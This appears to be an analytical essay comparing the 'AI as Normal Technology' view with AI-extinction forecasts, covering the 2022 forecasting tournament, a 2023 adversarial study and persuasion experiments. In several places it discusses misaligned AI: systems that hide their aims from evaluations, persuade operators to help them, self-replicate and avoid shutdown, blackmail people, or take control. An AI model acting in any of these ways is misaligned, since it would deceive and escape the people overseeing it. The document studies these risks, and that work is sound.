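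Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's capabilities to keep growing, and want to stop capable systems from acquiring power. Their methods come from ordinary engineering: audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs, and giving each program access only to what it needs. The AI Futures Project accepts that these methods are valuable while AI is close to human ability, but doubts that they will work later. People who work in ordinary computer security assume that attackers have limited resources and that the spam filter is not secretly helping the attackers. An intelligence agency cannot make those assumptions, so it also checks whether its own agents are loyal, and alignment is the equivalent of that check for AI.

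Narayanan and Kapoor's confidence that people can control AI comes partly from their view that AI will not be meaningfully more capable than people who use AI. oliviahelens compares this view with what happened in chess. After Garry Kasparov lost to the computer Deep Blue in 1997, he argued for some twenty years that a person and a computer together could beat the strongest computer alone. By about 2013, the person no longer improved the computer's play. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to the computer's speed, which they think matters in few other areas.

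The dispute about learning from accidents matters more for extinction risk. Wiring became safer because each fire was small and visible, and left people who could rewrite the rules. If each failure had a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing everyone, an industry that needed a hundred failures to become safe would have a nearly 10% chance of killing everyone before it got there. The AI Futures Project warns that people may get "exactly one chance" with the biggest risk. A clean record would also give little reassurance if a system were hiding its aims. Even the Therac-25 radiation therapy machine at Tyler, which had no aims to hide, had a clean record until its fault appeared.

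Both sides can cite an incident from July 2025. After an update, the chatbot Grok, which answers questions on the social network X, called itself "MechaHitler" and posted violent abuse for hours. Its owners briefly took it down and then restored it, and millions of people kept asking it for facts. Alexander and his colleagues see this as proof that companies release systems widely without waiting for them to show good behaviour. But the failure was public, limited in its effects and followed by a correction, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The incident is not evidence about systems that behave well until it is too late to correct them.

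In their April essay, Narayanan and Kapoor expected early tests to weed out dangerous systems before anyone trusted them. They have since moved somewhat on that point. In November 2025 they and three *AI 2027* authors signed Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which says that alignment is unsolved and that AI systems will continue to be misaligned, often in ways that evaluations miss. *Common Ground* advises people to treat every system as possibly misaligned, to avoid giving any system enough power to cause a catastrophe, and to keep current AI from running critical systems autonomously. If tests often miss misalignment, safety depends more on the limits to power, which work only if companies and governments choose to keep them.

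### Whether a speculative risk can wait

Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk may be zero and that research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, and further measurements then resolved the uncertainty. They contrast this with nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold and observation is unlikely to remove it.

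Alexander and his colleagues think the distinction is incoherent. Forecasters disagree about nuclear war too. A quarter of forecasters on the site Metaculus put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 at 16% or less, and another quarter put it at 40% or more. New facts, such as whether China's leader plans to invade Taiwan soon, could change those figures a great deal. oliviahelens adds that the danger from AI depends on billions of decisions about how to use it, which makes it more like nuclear war than like an asteroid on a fixed path.

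Even if the distinction holds, it does not justify waiting, just as astronomers did not ignore the asteroid YR4 while they were measuring it. If the true risk is equally likely to be zero or 10%, the risk to plan for is 5% until research shows which it is.

The AI Futures Project compares Narayanan and Kapoor's category of speculative risk with the thinking of people Tyler Cowen called "base-raters" on 3 March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Base-raters thought very bad outcomes unlikely because the world seldom changes quickly, while "growthers" extrapolated the rising number of cases. Cowen was not sure who was right, though his concerns were rising. The base-raters were relying on the historical record, and they were wrong. The comparison is only partly fair as a criticism of Narayanan and Kapoor, who oppose restrictions based on speculative risks but also want early-warning systems,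 reports of AI incidents and protection for whistleblowers. The AI Futures Project wants many of the same things.

### The prediction about persuasion

In their 2025 essay, Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own self-interest. They thought people were already close to the best possible performance at these tasks. Researchers have since come close to testing the prediction. It matters for safety because, in one common account of how people could lose control of AI, an AI talks its operators into helping it.

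*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with an AI system or a human persuader, and rated it again. The persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters had chosen the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. They shifted opinion by 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did, and AI shifted it by 4.6 points more than they did. In the second experiment, 43 of the debaters returned after practising against the AI and studying what it would have written in their place. The AI still shifted opinion by 4.1 points more than they did.

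The researchers also slowed the AI down and shortened its messages. In the first experiment, the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54-word replies, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the AI had to write messages of about 51 words and wait about 92 seconds to send them, it no longer had an advantage over the coached debaters. In the last experiment, without these limits, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real money for Save the Children.

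Read strictly, Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction is still untested. They limited it to persuading people to act against their own interests, and they had already argued that charity is a poor test of that because people often donate willingly. They made this point about an earlier study in which some people gave up a £20 bonus. They were also thinking especially of teams of people with simple software, whereas these debaters worked alone. If the prediction had covered persuasion in general, it would now be false, at least for conversations in text.

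The reasoning behind Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction looks much weaker, though. They treated chess as a special case because they thought speed matters there but seldom elsewhere. In these conversations, the AI had no measurable advantage without its greater speed and longer messages. Narayanan and Kapoor wondered how much to allow for minor human limitations, such as limited patience when persuading. The more they allow for these, the less their prediction applies to real AI systems, because chatbots are only made to type slowly in experiments.

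The way AI persuades people may limit what it can persuade them to do. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments in which AI changed minds mainly by supplying relevant facts. Facts can persuade someone to support a policy, but they may be less effective at getting a guard to break the rules. This is only modestly reassuring, because an AI system can produce false claims as fast as true ones.

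oliviahelens considers the prediction already refuted, and cites suicides that followed long conversations with chatbots and a man who planned to kill Queen Elizabeth II after talking to one. These are terrible cases, and they suggest that chatbots can contribute to acts against a person's own interests. But they don't show whether AI is better at this than a human manipulator, which is what the prediction concerns. The prediction about forecasting may soon get a clearer test. The same essay cites the Forecasting Research Institute's finding that AI has overtaken the median member of the public, and its projection that AI will match the best human forecasters by mid-2027.

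### When the comparison would stop applying

Some critics think "normal" is the wrong word. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) objects that AI is far more unknowable than electricity or the internet. *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the word hardly fits a future in which AI gradually becomes able to replace people in most of what they do. In the guide, Narayanan and Kapoor partly concede the point. They write that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. They also say that AI's social effects are very hard to predict.

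The joint statement defines strong AGI (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and more cheaply. Its signatories agree that AI will be a normal technology before that point, but that if strong AGI arrives and comes into use within the next decade, it will not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor say their view would then have failed, or at least stopped being useful. They expect slower progress toward strong AGI because they think such systems would have to learn from experience in the real world.

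Narayanan and Kapoor claim that nobody will soon build a system better than people at everything, and they decline to predict what happens after the period they describe. They do not claim that such a system would be as safe as the power grid, which greatly limits what an optimist can conclude from the comparison with electricity.

Some of the joint statement's expectations about AI already look too cautious. The signatories wrote that, before strong AGI, AI would not be able to operate autonomously for long periods. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of AI agents had built an operating system from a single prompt for $916.92. Kapoor, Narayanan and three colleagues criticised the announcement in their newsletter because the prompt was thousands of lines long and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. But they accepted that it added to mounting evidence that agents can work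 on certain tasks for very long periods with little or no help. The signatories also expected that AI would still be unable to discover new science independently in early 2029. By 2026 oliviahelens could cite an OpenAI model that had disproved a central conjecture in discrete geometry.

Narayanan and Kapoor have kept the comparison and are expanding the essay into a book. *At a glance*, an index of their work, lists a June 2026 essay, subtitled "Coding agents as normal technology", which argues that AI has not replaced software engineers and won't. In August they followed it with early evidence from two case studies that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The August finding bears more directly on extinction, because an AI system that could do such research would be close to the kind of self-improvement that they say would make their thesis more likely to be wrong.

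## The 2022 forecasting tournament

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can justify a probability of extinction from AI, but in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they called the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament the most elaborate and well-executed attempt to produce one. The Forecasting Research Institute held the tournament from June to October 2022. The superforecasters, who had unusually good records of predicting events up to about two years ahead, gave a median chance of 0.38% that AI would cause extinction by 2100. The median AI expert gave 3%.

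In their written explanations for the 0.38% estimate, the superforecasters focused mostly on how hard it would be to kill everyone and how long advanced AI would take to arrive. This suggests that they did not reach the figure by considering how rarely inventions have caused disasters, although good forecasters usually start from base rates.

### How the tournament worked

The institute recruited 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. The experts came from several fields, including nuclear weapons and biology, so only some of them were specialists in AI. Ezra Karger, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and one of the organisers, described the four stages in an interview, Rodriguez and Harris's *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (2024):

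1. Each participant made forecasts alone.
2. Participants revised their forecasts in teams of their own kind, superforecasters with superforecasters and experts with experts.
3. The organisers merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other.
4. Each team looked at the other teams' forecasts and could revise its own.

All participants had to forecast the main risks, and each also received a random selection from 45 shorter-term questions. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, Clancy (2023) counts 59 questions in total and reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament. Teammates voted for the most useful comments, and the institute paid cash prizes to the people who wrote them. The discussion exceeded five million words, and each team summarised its arguments in a written rationale.

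The institute could not wait until 2100 to pay the winners, and an extinction would leave nobody to pay, so it used reciprocal scoring for dates after 2030. Participants gave their own forecasts and predicted those of the other superforecasters and experts. Those who best predicted the others' forecasts scored highest. The method assumes that careful thought brings people closer to the truth, so the best guess about other careful people's answers is the right answer.

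Participants with high reciprocal scores gave lower estimates of risk. The top fifth of superforecasters had a median of 0.088% for extinction from AI by 2100, less than a quarter of the median for all superforecasters. But superforecasters scored better than experts only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, and the two groups predicted the experts about equally well. Superforecasters are a small community and often discuss forecasts with each other, so a high score may partly reflect knowing one's colleagues.

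### The forecasts

In the tournament, a catastrophe meant the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the world's population below 5,000.

| Median forecast for 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction from AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction from nuclear weapons | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from natural causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |
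| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |

The expert figures for AI and nuclear weapons come from specialists in those fields. The totals of 1% and 6% are easy to mistake for the AI forecasts, and Karger mixed them up at one point in the interview.

Estimates varied widely around these medians in both groups. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, a quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and another quarter at 0.25% or less. A quarter of the superforecasters gave 1% or more, and another quarter almost zero.

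The AI experts' median forecast was 5.6 times the superforecasters' for catastrophe and 7.9 times for extinction. The two groups therefore disagreed mostly about whether AI will kill a tenth of humanity, and much less about whether a disaster on that scale would go on to kill nearly everyone.

The groups agreed about asteroids and other natural causes, for which scientists can estimate a base rate from millions of years of evidence. They disagreed about AI and nuclear weapons, for which the historical record provides no such rate. Karger took the agreement on natural causes to mean that the experts were not simply gloomier about everything or worse at handling small probabilities.

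Neither threshold covers a future in which AI systems take permanent control but leave most people alive. Toby Ord's estimate of a 1 in 10 chance of existential catastrophe from AI over the next century includes such futures, so it is not directly comparable with the 3% or the 0.38%.

When the institute asked the superforecasters how they would divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent existential risks, they gave AI the largest share despite their low figure for it. They also thought nuclear weapons were more likely than AI to cause a catastrophe by 2100, and put the nuclear risk at 4%.

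### Appeals to history in the rationales

One team came close to appealing to the record. It argued that killing nearly everyone would take an enormous logistical effort, which made extinction very improbable on "even the most expansive interpretation of the base rate". The team did not say in the quoted passage which base rate it meant, but since the sentence is about the difficulty of killing people, it was probably how often anything kills on that scale, not how often inventions do. Members of another team seem to have thought there was no base rate to use, because they warned that forecasters tend to underestimate humanity's defences in uncertain scenarios that lack one.

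The institute published many quotations from the rationales in two posts. One covers the risk from AI, and the other, written with Hadshar, covers when advanced AI might arrive. The teams cited history in these quotations, but for other purposes.

| History the teams cited | What they concluded | Effect on the risk forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier predictions of human-level AI, such as the inventor Ray Kurzweil's, proved too optimistic | Advanced AI will take longer than its enthusiasts expect | Lower |
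| People have repeatedly attacked computer systems | States, criminals and protesters will attack AI systems and slow their development | Lower |
| Computers have improved enormously over 78 years | Even a fraction of that progress would produce far more powerful machines | Higher |
| Armed forces adopt new technologies without understanding them well | AI could lead to a nuclear war | Higher |
| COVID-19 disrupted supply chains | AI could do great harm by controlling them | Higher |

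None of the quoted passages contains the argument that AI is unlikely to kill everyone because electricity, computing or any other invention did not. The team that discussed attacks on computers relied on computing's bad record, reasoning that AI would also be vulnerable and would therefore advance more slowly. The quotations are a small selection from a very long discussion, so somebody may have made the argument elsewhere in it. But if the argument had been a main reason for the low forecasts, it would probably have been quoted.

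The argument about failed predictions resembles Jeffrey Miron's list of failed alarms, but the teams cited people who had expected too much of AI, while Miron's best-known examples are people who expected too little of computers and the internet. Both kinds of mistake are real, and a writer can support either conclusion by choosing which mistakes to cite.

### Why the low forecasts were low

The most common argument against extinction was that some people would be almost impossible to reach. One team pointed out that two million people live in the Sahara, and that about ten thousand people live in uncontacted tribes, which need nothing from the rest of the world. Another team thought that even an AI determined to turn everything into paperclips would not search every small island and jungle village. A third compared people in remote Papua New Guinea to raccoons, which an AI would have no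 reason to exterminate because they pose little or no threat to it.

This is a good argument against extinction by hunting people down, and the threshold of 5,000 makes it stronger. It is weaker against an AI that makes the planet uninhabitable as a side effect. One team imagined an AI lowering atmospheric oxygen to stop metal from corroding, and another suggested that it might cool the climate because computers run better in the cold. Both scenarios are speculative, but remoteness would give no protection in either. The argument also matters much less at the lower threshold, since an attacker could kill a tenth of humanity in large cities alone.

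Other low forecasts depended on how people would respond. Some participants expected governments to regulate AI, or armed forces to fight back while a hostile system was still trying to secure factories, mines and chips. One team saw no reason to let AI control nuclear weapons, because faster decisions would bring no benefit and the system might misread its sensors. Another thought armed forces would give AI that control anyway, since they want to respond more quickly to a suspected attack. Neither quoted passage mentions NORAD's false warnings in 1979 and 1980, which would have been useful evidence here.

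The superforecasters also expected AI to affect the economy gradually. They gave a less than 3% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year by 2100, while the five AI experts who answered gave a median of 25%. Yet both groups expected that this century would bring an AI that could pass a demanding conversation test, answer expert questions, solve programming problems and learn a difficult video game. The superforecasters' median date was 2060, and the experts' was 2046. Karger explained the difference over growth by saying that people might absorb new abilities slowly and under regulation. Narayanan and Kapoor later made a similar argument about diffusion.

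### How many past cases 0.38% would require

Under the Jeffreys formula, a clean record of n technologies gives a probability of 0.5/(n + 1), so it would take about 131 technologies to support the participants' figure of 0.38%. The participants did not derive that figure by counting technologies. The table gives the results for the two other standard formulas and for the AI experts' 3%.

| Forecast of extinction from AI | Cases needed, Jeffreys | Cases needed, Laplace | Cases needed, 95% upper bound |
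|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 0.38% | 131 | 261 | 787 |
| AI experts, 3% | 16 | 31 | 98 |

Bekar, Carlaw and Lipsey list 24 technologies, far fewer than the 131 needed for a Jeffreys estimate as low as the superforecasters' figure. Their list gives an estimate of 2.0%, which is closer to the experts' figure. Scott Alexander's hundred inventions give 0.5%, which is closer to the superforecasters' figure, but only if all hundred count as separate trials.

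Even 131 good cases would not make the two figures comparable, because a count of technologies gives a chance per technology with no time limit, while the tournament's question covered the 78 years to 2100. With only 24 cases, a forecaster who already thought that major inventions very rarely threaten humanity could defend a figure well below 0.38%, but the figure would come mainly from that belief.

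### If AGI arrives by 2070

After the tournament, the institute asked participants to suppose that AGI had arrived by 2070. It defined AGI as cheap AI systems that could fully replace human labour, or a transformation of comparable size.

| Extinction forecast | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| From AI by 2100, without assuming AGI | 0.225% | 2% |
| By 2100, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
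| By 2200, if AGI arrives by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row differ from the main results because they cover only the people who answered the later survey. The 78 superforecasters who answered gave a median chance of 13% that AGI would arrive by 2070, so doubts about timing clearly lowered their forecast of extinction, which more than quadrupled when they assumed AGI. Even then, their figure for 2100 was lower than the AI experts' figure without that assumption. When both groups assumed AGI, the experts' figure was still about six times the superforecasters', down from about nine times. The superforecasters doubted that AGI would come soon, but they also mostly thought that humanity would survive it.

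The increase from 0.225% to 1% may partly reflect a change in the question. The tournament asked about extinction caused by AI. The later survey asked for the probability of human extinction assuming AGI, apparently without saying that AI had to be the cause. The superforecasters had already given a median of 1% for extinction from all causes. Some of them may have included nuclear war and pandemics in their later answers, in which case their forecast for AI rose by less than the difference between the two figures.

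### Objections to the forecasts

Many participants contributed little to the discussion. One participant classed as a superforecaster wrote that only about a third of the group joined in, and that one member thought humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. Another participant recalled a forecaster who expected fewer than 100 more people ever to be born. According to comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. Other participants who commented described waiting more than a week for replies from teammates they knew only by username.

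Nobody can tell how much this affected the medians, which a few absurd answers would barely change. The lack of debate better explains why so few people changed their minds. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither side materially changed the other's views in four months. One superforecaster who was worried about AI found that many others took its recent progress for the kind of hype that had led to earlier disappointments, and could not get them to look closely at the reasons for thinking otherwise. A participant from the opposite camp complained that the worried people understood machine learning only superficially. Karger replied that in the institute's 2023 follow-up people spent 50 to 100 hours on AI alone and still hardly converged.

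The sample may also have been unrepresentative. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of effective altruists, a movement that takes existential risk seriously, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. This could have raised the experts' median. But Karger pointed out that the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, and that three superforecasters had refused because they thought the risks were not real. If such refusals were common, a complete sample of superforecasters would have given an even lower figure.

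A more serious problem is that people's answers depend heavily on how a question presents small probabilities. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% when the institute asked for a percentage and 1 in 15 million when it asked for odds. An institute employee, writing in a personal capacity, thought this would affect the tournament less because most of the experts already had opinions and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. That is plausible, but a critic noted that even a far smaller effect could change the results enormously. If asking for odds had reduced the superforecasters' answers only a thousandfold, their median would have been about 1 in 260,000.

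The background material may have influenced participants too. It listed seven earlier estimates of the risk from AI, and four were exactly 5%. A critic suspected this had kept the experts' median close to 5%. One participant, who put the risk at 22%, thought others had treated Ord's 10% as the most pessimistic respectable view and avoided going above it. The list could therefore have pulled answers up or down, depending on where participants started.

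Besides their general objection about reference classes, Narayanan and Kapoor objected that the participants' rationales used no quantitative models. They thought the rationales contained the kind of speculation anyone might produce, so the participants' guesses deserved no special trust. They also suspected that such forecasts are too high, partly because people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it.

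A defender of the tournament can reply that forecasters sometimes do well without an obvious base rate. Forecasters on the website Metaculus put the chance of a Russian invasion of Ukraine at 34% in mid-December 2021 and 70% by 11 February 2022, while some commentators were still ruling it out. This example supports the defence only a little, because there had been many earlier invasions to learn from and Russian troops were visibly gathering. A more modest defence is that numbers make disagreements clear, because one person's "high risk" may be 2% and another's 40%. Karger advised anyone making a decision to try both 0.3% and 3% and see whether the decision changed. He did not claim that the right answer lay between the two medians.

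If AI has no reference class, that is a bigger problem for appeals to the safety record of past technologies than for the tournament. A superforecaster who thought extinction unlikely because remote islands are hard to reach would still have an argument without any historical comparisons, while someone who relied on the number of harmless inventions would not.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

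By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers, counting different dates as separate questions. The Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of them in September 2025, which it summarised in *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*. Both groups had badly underestimated AI progress. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

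| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters' median date for the olympiad result was 2035. AI reached the gold-medal standard ten years earlier and soon went far beyond school competitions. The experts gave each of the four results more than twice the probability the superforecasters did, but they also thought each was less likely than not.

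These results count against the argument that AI would arrive late because earlier predictions of it had failed. People who relied on this inference from the historical record were wrong about mathematics. Both groups overestimated progress in green hydrogen and in machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air, so they were not making a general mistake about technology. The experts' forecasts for these two technologies were further off than the superforecasters'.

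Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate. Individually, neither group beat two simple formulas, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this to the many questions about slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. The result gives some support for starting from the past when forecasting a few years ahead. But a forecast of no change is accurate only until something changes, and it would have been wrong about all four AI results.

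The institute also found almost no relationship between accuracy on these short-term questions and worry about extinction from AI. The superforecasters' errors about mathematics and skill at geopolitics therefore do not show whether the 0.38% estimate is too low or right. Karger had warned in 2024 that the test might settle little, because worried and unworried participants had made similar short-term forecasts.

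The next large group of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who wrote an influential book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the AI experts 9%.

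## The 2023 study of why forecasters and AI-risk experts disagree

The Forecasting Research Institute followed the tournament with a smaller study in April and May 2023 to learn why people who had heard each other's arguments still disagreed so much. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, calls the study an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to identify the evidence that would change their minds. The paper quotes the participants at length, so readers can see how sceptical forecasters use history when they think about AI.

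### Design and forecasts

The organisers recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two experts), all of whom had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. They also recruited eleven people who were worried about AI, mostly safety researchers, some of them recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study. Over eight weeks the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31. Participants argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other side, in which both had to summarise the other's views.

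The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The study defined this as extinction, or a collapse that begins before 2100 and keeps either the population below one million or world output below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. AI would count as the cause if more than 80% of a panel of Open Philanthropy researchers believed that the catastrophe would not have happened without AI developed after 2022. This rule is broad; one sceptic, Blake (all the names are aliases), noted that it would probably cover a nuclear war if AI had led to the war by shifting the balance of power.

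| Chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Range at the end | 0.0001% to 2% | 2.4% to 55% |

The debate contributed little to the small convergence in forecasts. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts and none raised them, but three of the six attributed this to the growing political attention to AI. One sceptic raised their forecast after noticing that they had about a 50% chance of changing it within seven years, almost certainly upwards, which suggested that their current forecast was too low.

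Rosenberg and colleagues doubt that misunderstanding explains the disagreement, because each side could summarise most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the study pointed out that the sceptics' version of the concerned group's arguments left out the first one on that group's own list, which was that survival requires many things to go right.

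Evidence from the next few years would also do little to resolve the disagreement. The most useful question the participants found was whether, by the end of 2030, testers would conclude that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. A typical sceptic and concerned participant were 22.7 percentage points apart in their forecasts of catastrophe, and learning the answer would narrow that gap to about 21.5 points on average.

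### Two starting points

Rosenberg and colleagues suspected that the participants disagreed about more than AI. The sceptics tended to assume that the world usually changes slowly, so humanity is unlikely to go extinct rapidly. The concerned group started from the fact that when a more intelligent species arrives, it has often caused less intelligent ones to go extinct, as when large mammals died out on most continents as humans spread. Scott Alexander's count of successor species relies on a similar comparison.

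Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence but disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics thought it was the claim that AI would kill off a species that had survived for hundreds of thousands of years, while the concerned group thought it was the claim that people would survive alongside machines smarter than themselves.

The starting point affected how people calculated the risk. A sceptic typically listed the steps needed for humanity to die out and multiplied their probabilities. If there are five steps, and each has a 50% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the risk is about 3%. Teshi, a concerned participant, called this "default-success" reasoning and contrasted it with "default-failure" reasoning, which lists what has to go right. If survival requires five things, each with an 80% chance, humanity has only a 33% chance of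 surviving. Both methods tend to leave out alternative routes, so the first underestimates the risk if there are other ways to die out, and the second overestimates it if there are other ways to survive.

In one recorded call, the concerned participant Wesley compared humanity to someone driving a car with a stuck accelerator. The car keeps getting faster, so the miles already covered safely are little comfort. Blake partly accepted the comparison, but replied that a forecast of extinction by 2100 requires the car to crash within one particular tenth of a mile. Blake found it suspicious that the deadline was about one human lifetime away, as if the present generation had to be at the centre of history.

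Blake thought that AI capable of causing extinction might arrive this century and was not sure that anyone would invent adequate safeguards in time, but still put the risk at about 1 in 1,000. Wesley could not reconcile these views. The moderator suggested that Blake was assigning most of the probability to outcomes nobody had thought of, and Wesley asked why humans should end up fine in 99% of those. This is a good question, and it applies equally to Tyler Cowen's agnosticism. But Wesley also argued that humans would not be alive in most random rearrangements of the universe's atoms. This argument fails for the same reason as Zvi Mowshowitz's similar argument against Cowen.

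An appendix sorts most of the written disagreement into four areas:

- **Timing.** The sceptics expected AI to take longer to become dangerous, partly because they thought it would need much better robots. Their opponents replied that AI could act through computers or by bribing and blackmailing people.
- **Goals.** The sceptics saw no reason to expect goals that involve killing everyone, since an AI could want almost anything. The concerned group answered that nearly any goal is easier to achieve with more resources and without human interference.
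- **Killing everyone.** The sceptics again pointed to people in remote places. Pascal, from the concerned group, suggested that AI might first transform the economy so that very few people still lived out of reach.
- **Society's response.** James, a sceptic, compared humanity to an immune system that reacts to early harm. Riley, on the other side, cited the Cuban missile crisis and the weak response to climate change.

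James also described a "warning paradox", in which the experts' alarm makes precautions more likely and so justifies a lower forecast of risk. A safe outcome would therefore not prove the experts wrong, as with the warnings about the ozone layer.

### The inventions they mentioned

No participant quoted in the study mentions electricity. Kim, a sceptic, comes closest, listing books, trucks, computer chips and better crop yields. Kim says each helped people produce more of the same thing, as when trucks made it cheaper to ship truck parts, but "these positive feedback loops don't explode". Kim uses these examples to argue that AI research might not suddenly accelerate once AI can do it, and draws no conclusion about whether the older inventions were safe.

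Xander replied that growth has historically depended on how fast people invent things, and that a company can build data centres to run digital researchers much faster than a human generation grows up. Dean, another sceptic, objected that data centres take years to build and that factories could not quickly produce five times as many chips.

The sceptics also took seriously the possibility that AI would remain a tool and affect the world much as the internet has. This is nearer to an appeal to the safety record, but it assumes that AI will not act on goals of its own, an assumption the concerned group disputed. When concerned participants summarised the sceptics' case, they included the idea that people might stop dangerous AI because they have controlled other dangerous technologies. The supporting quotations contain no example of such a technology, only the claim that the dangers will appear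 early enough for people to learn by trial and error.

Blake used a list of failed alarms that included the population bomb, the Halley's Comet scare, the fear that computers would fail in 2000, and nuclear war, though Blake admitted that "the jury's still out" on nuclear war. Like Jeffrey Miron's list, Blake's list is a count of predictions and has the same faults. Elsewhere Blake expected AI to raise the risk of catastrophe this century, just as nuclear weapons had in the last.

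Rosenberg and colleagues name four historical reference classes that came up: the Industrial Revolution, extinctions after the arrival of *Homo sapiens*, earlier fears about technology, and economic growth from new technologies. They do not list a count of inventions that did not cause human extinction.

### Who has to make the case

The concerned group trusted multi-step theoretical arguments more, while the sceptics wanted demonstrations. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary suggested that this difference came more from the positions the two sides were defending than from their temperaments. The commenter pointed out that nobody has ever built AI as capable as people, a technology that could kill everyone, or supply chains that could run without human workers. (The commenter left out nuclear war and engineered pandemics because they would probably leave survivors.)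 Arguing the sceptical side therefore lets you "wave your arms and say it's never happened before", while predicting a break with the past requires a model of why it will happen.

The size of this burden depends on the starting probability. To move from the sceptics' final 0.12% to the concerned group's 20%, a person would need evidence about 200 times more likely to appear if a catastrophe is coming than if it is not. Moving from 20% to 0.12% would take equally strong evidence against a catastrophe. Without such evidence, both sides stay roughly where they began, as these participants did.

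Another commenter, a superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament, accepted the explanation but thought it did not help the concerned group. The commenter argued that long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that one is probably weak if careful forecasters remain unpersuaded after studying it for many hours. A participant in the study objected that the organisers had chosen these forecasters for their scepticism. One of the two experts on the sceptical side replied that it was still informative that the forecasters had not changed their minds, because closer study could have exposed flaws in their early thinking. The result is some evidence that the argument is weak, particularly as the superforecasters in the tournament had barely changed their minds either, but a random sample would have been a much better test.

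An argument from precedent also needs a defence, because "it's never happened before" can describe a clean record or no record at all. Nobody has built AI more capable than people, so there have been no trials of it, and with n = 0 the Jeffreys formula returns its prior of 50%. To get a low figure from history, a sceptic has to count trials of something else, such as earlier inventions or years of human survival, and then explain why AI belongs with them. Wesley argued similarly in the study that different reference classes suggest different starting probabilities, which ought to weaken anyone's confidence in an extreme one. The sceptics listed the difficulty of using base rates for unprecedented events among the best arguments against their own view.

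The sceptics also expected one of the precedents to be broken. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant fields, slightly above the concerned group's 88%. Anyone who believes that cannot dismiss the risk on the grounds that such AI has never existed. They have to make a claim about AI itself, that it will be controllable, or harmless, or too weak in the physical world to kill everyone.

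The concerned group's precedent needs the same scrutiny. In a rare case of historical evidence changing a participant's forecast, one member of the group cut theirs from 22.9% to 17.5% after learning that the record of *Homo sapiens* driving other human species to extinction was less bleak than they had thought. The superforecaster who distrusted complicated arguments was more impressed by the simple argument that creating agents more powerful than people could end with those agents in charge. This forecaster called the argument a kind of base rate drawn from colonialism and empire, though a weak one, because people get to design the new agents.

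### A longer horizon and a lower threshold

The two groups' forecasts were proportionally closer when the organisers changed the question. The sceptics' median for the chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 was 1%, and the concerned group's was 32%, or 32 times as high. For existential catastrophe, the ratio was about 170 at the end of the study.

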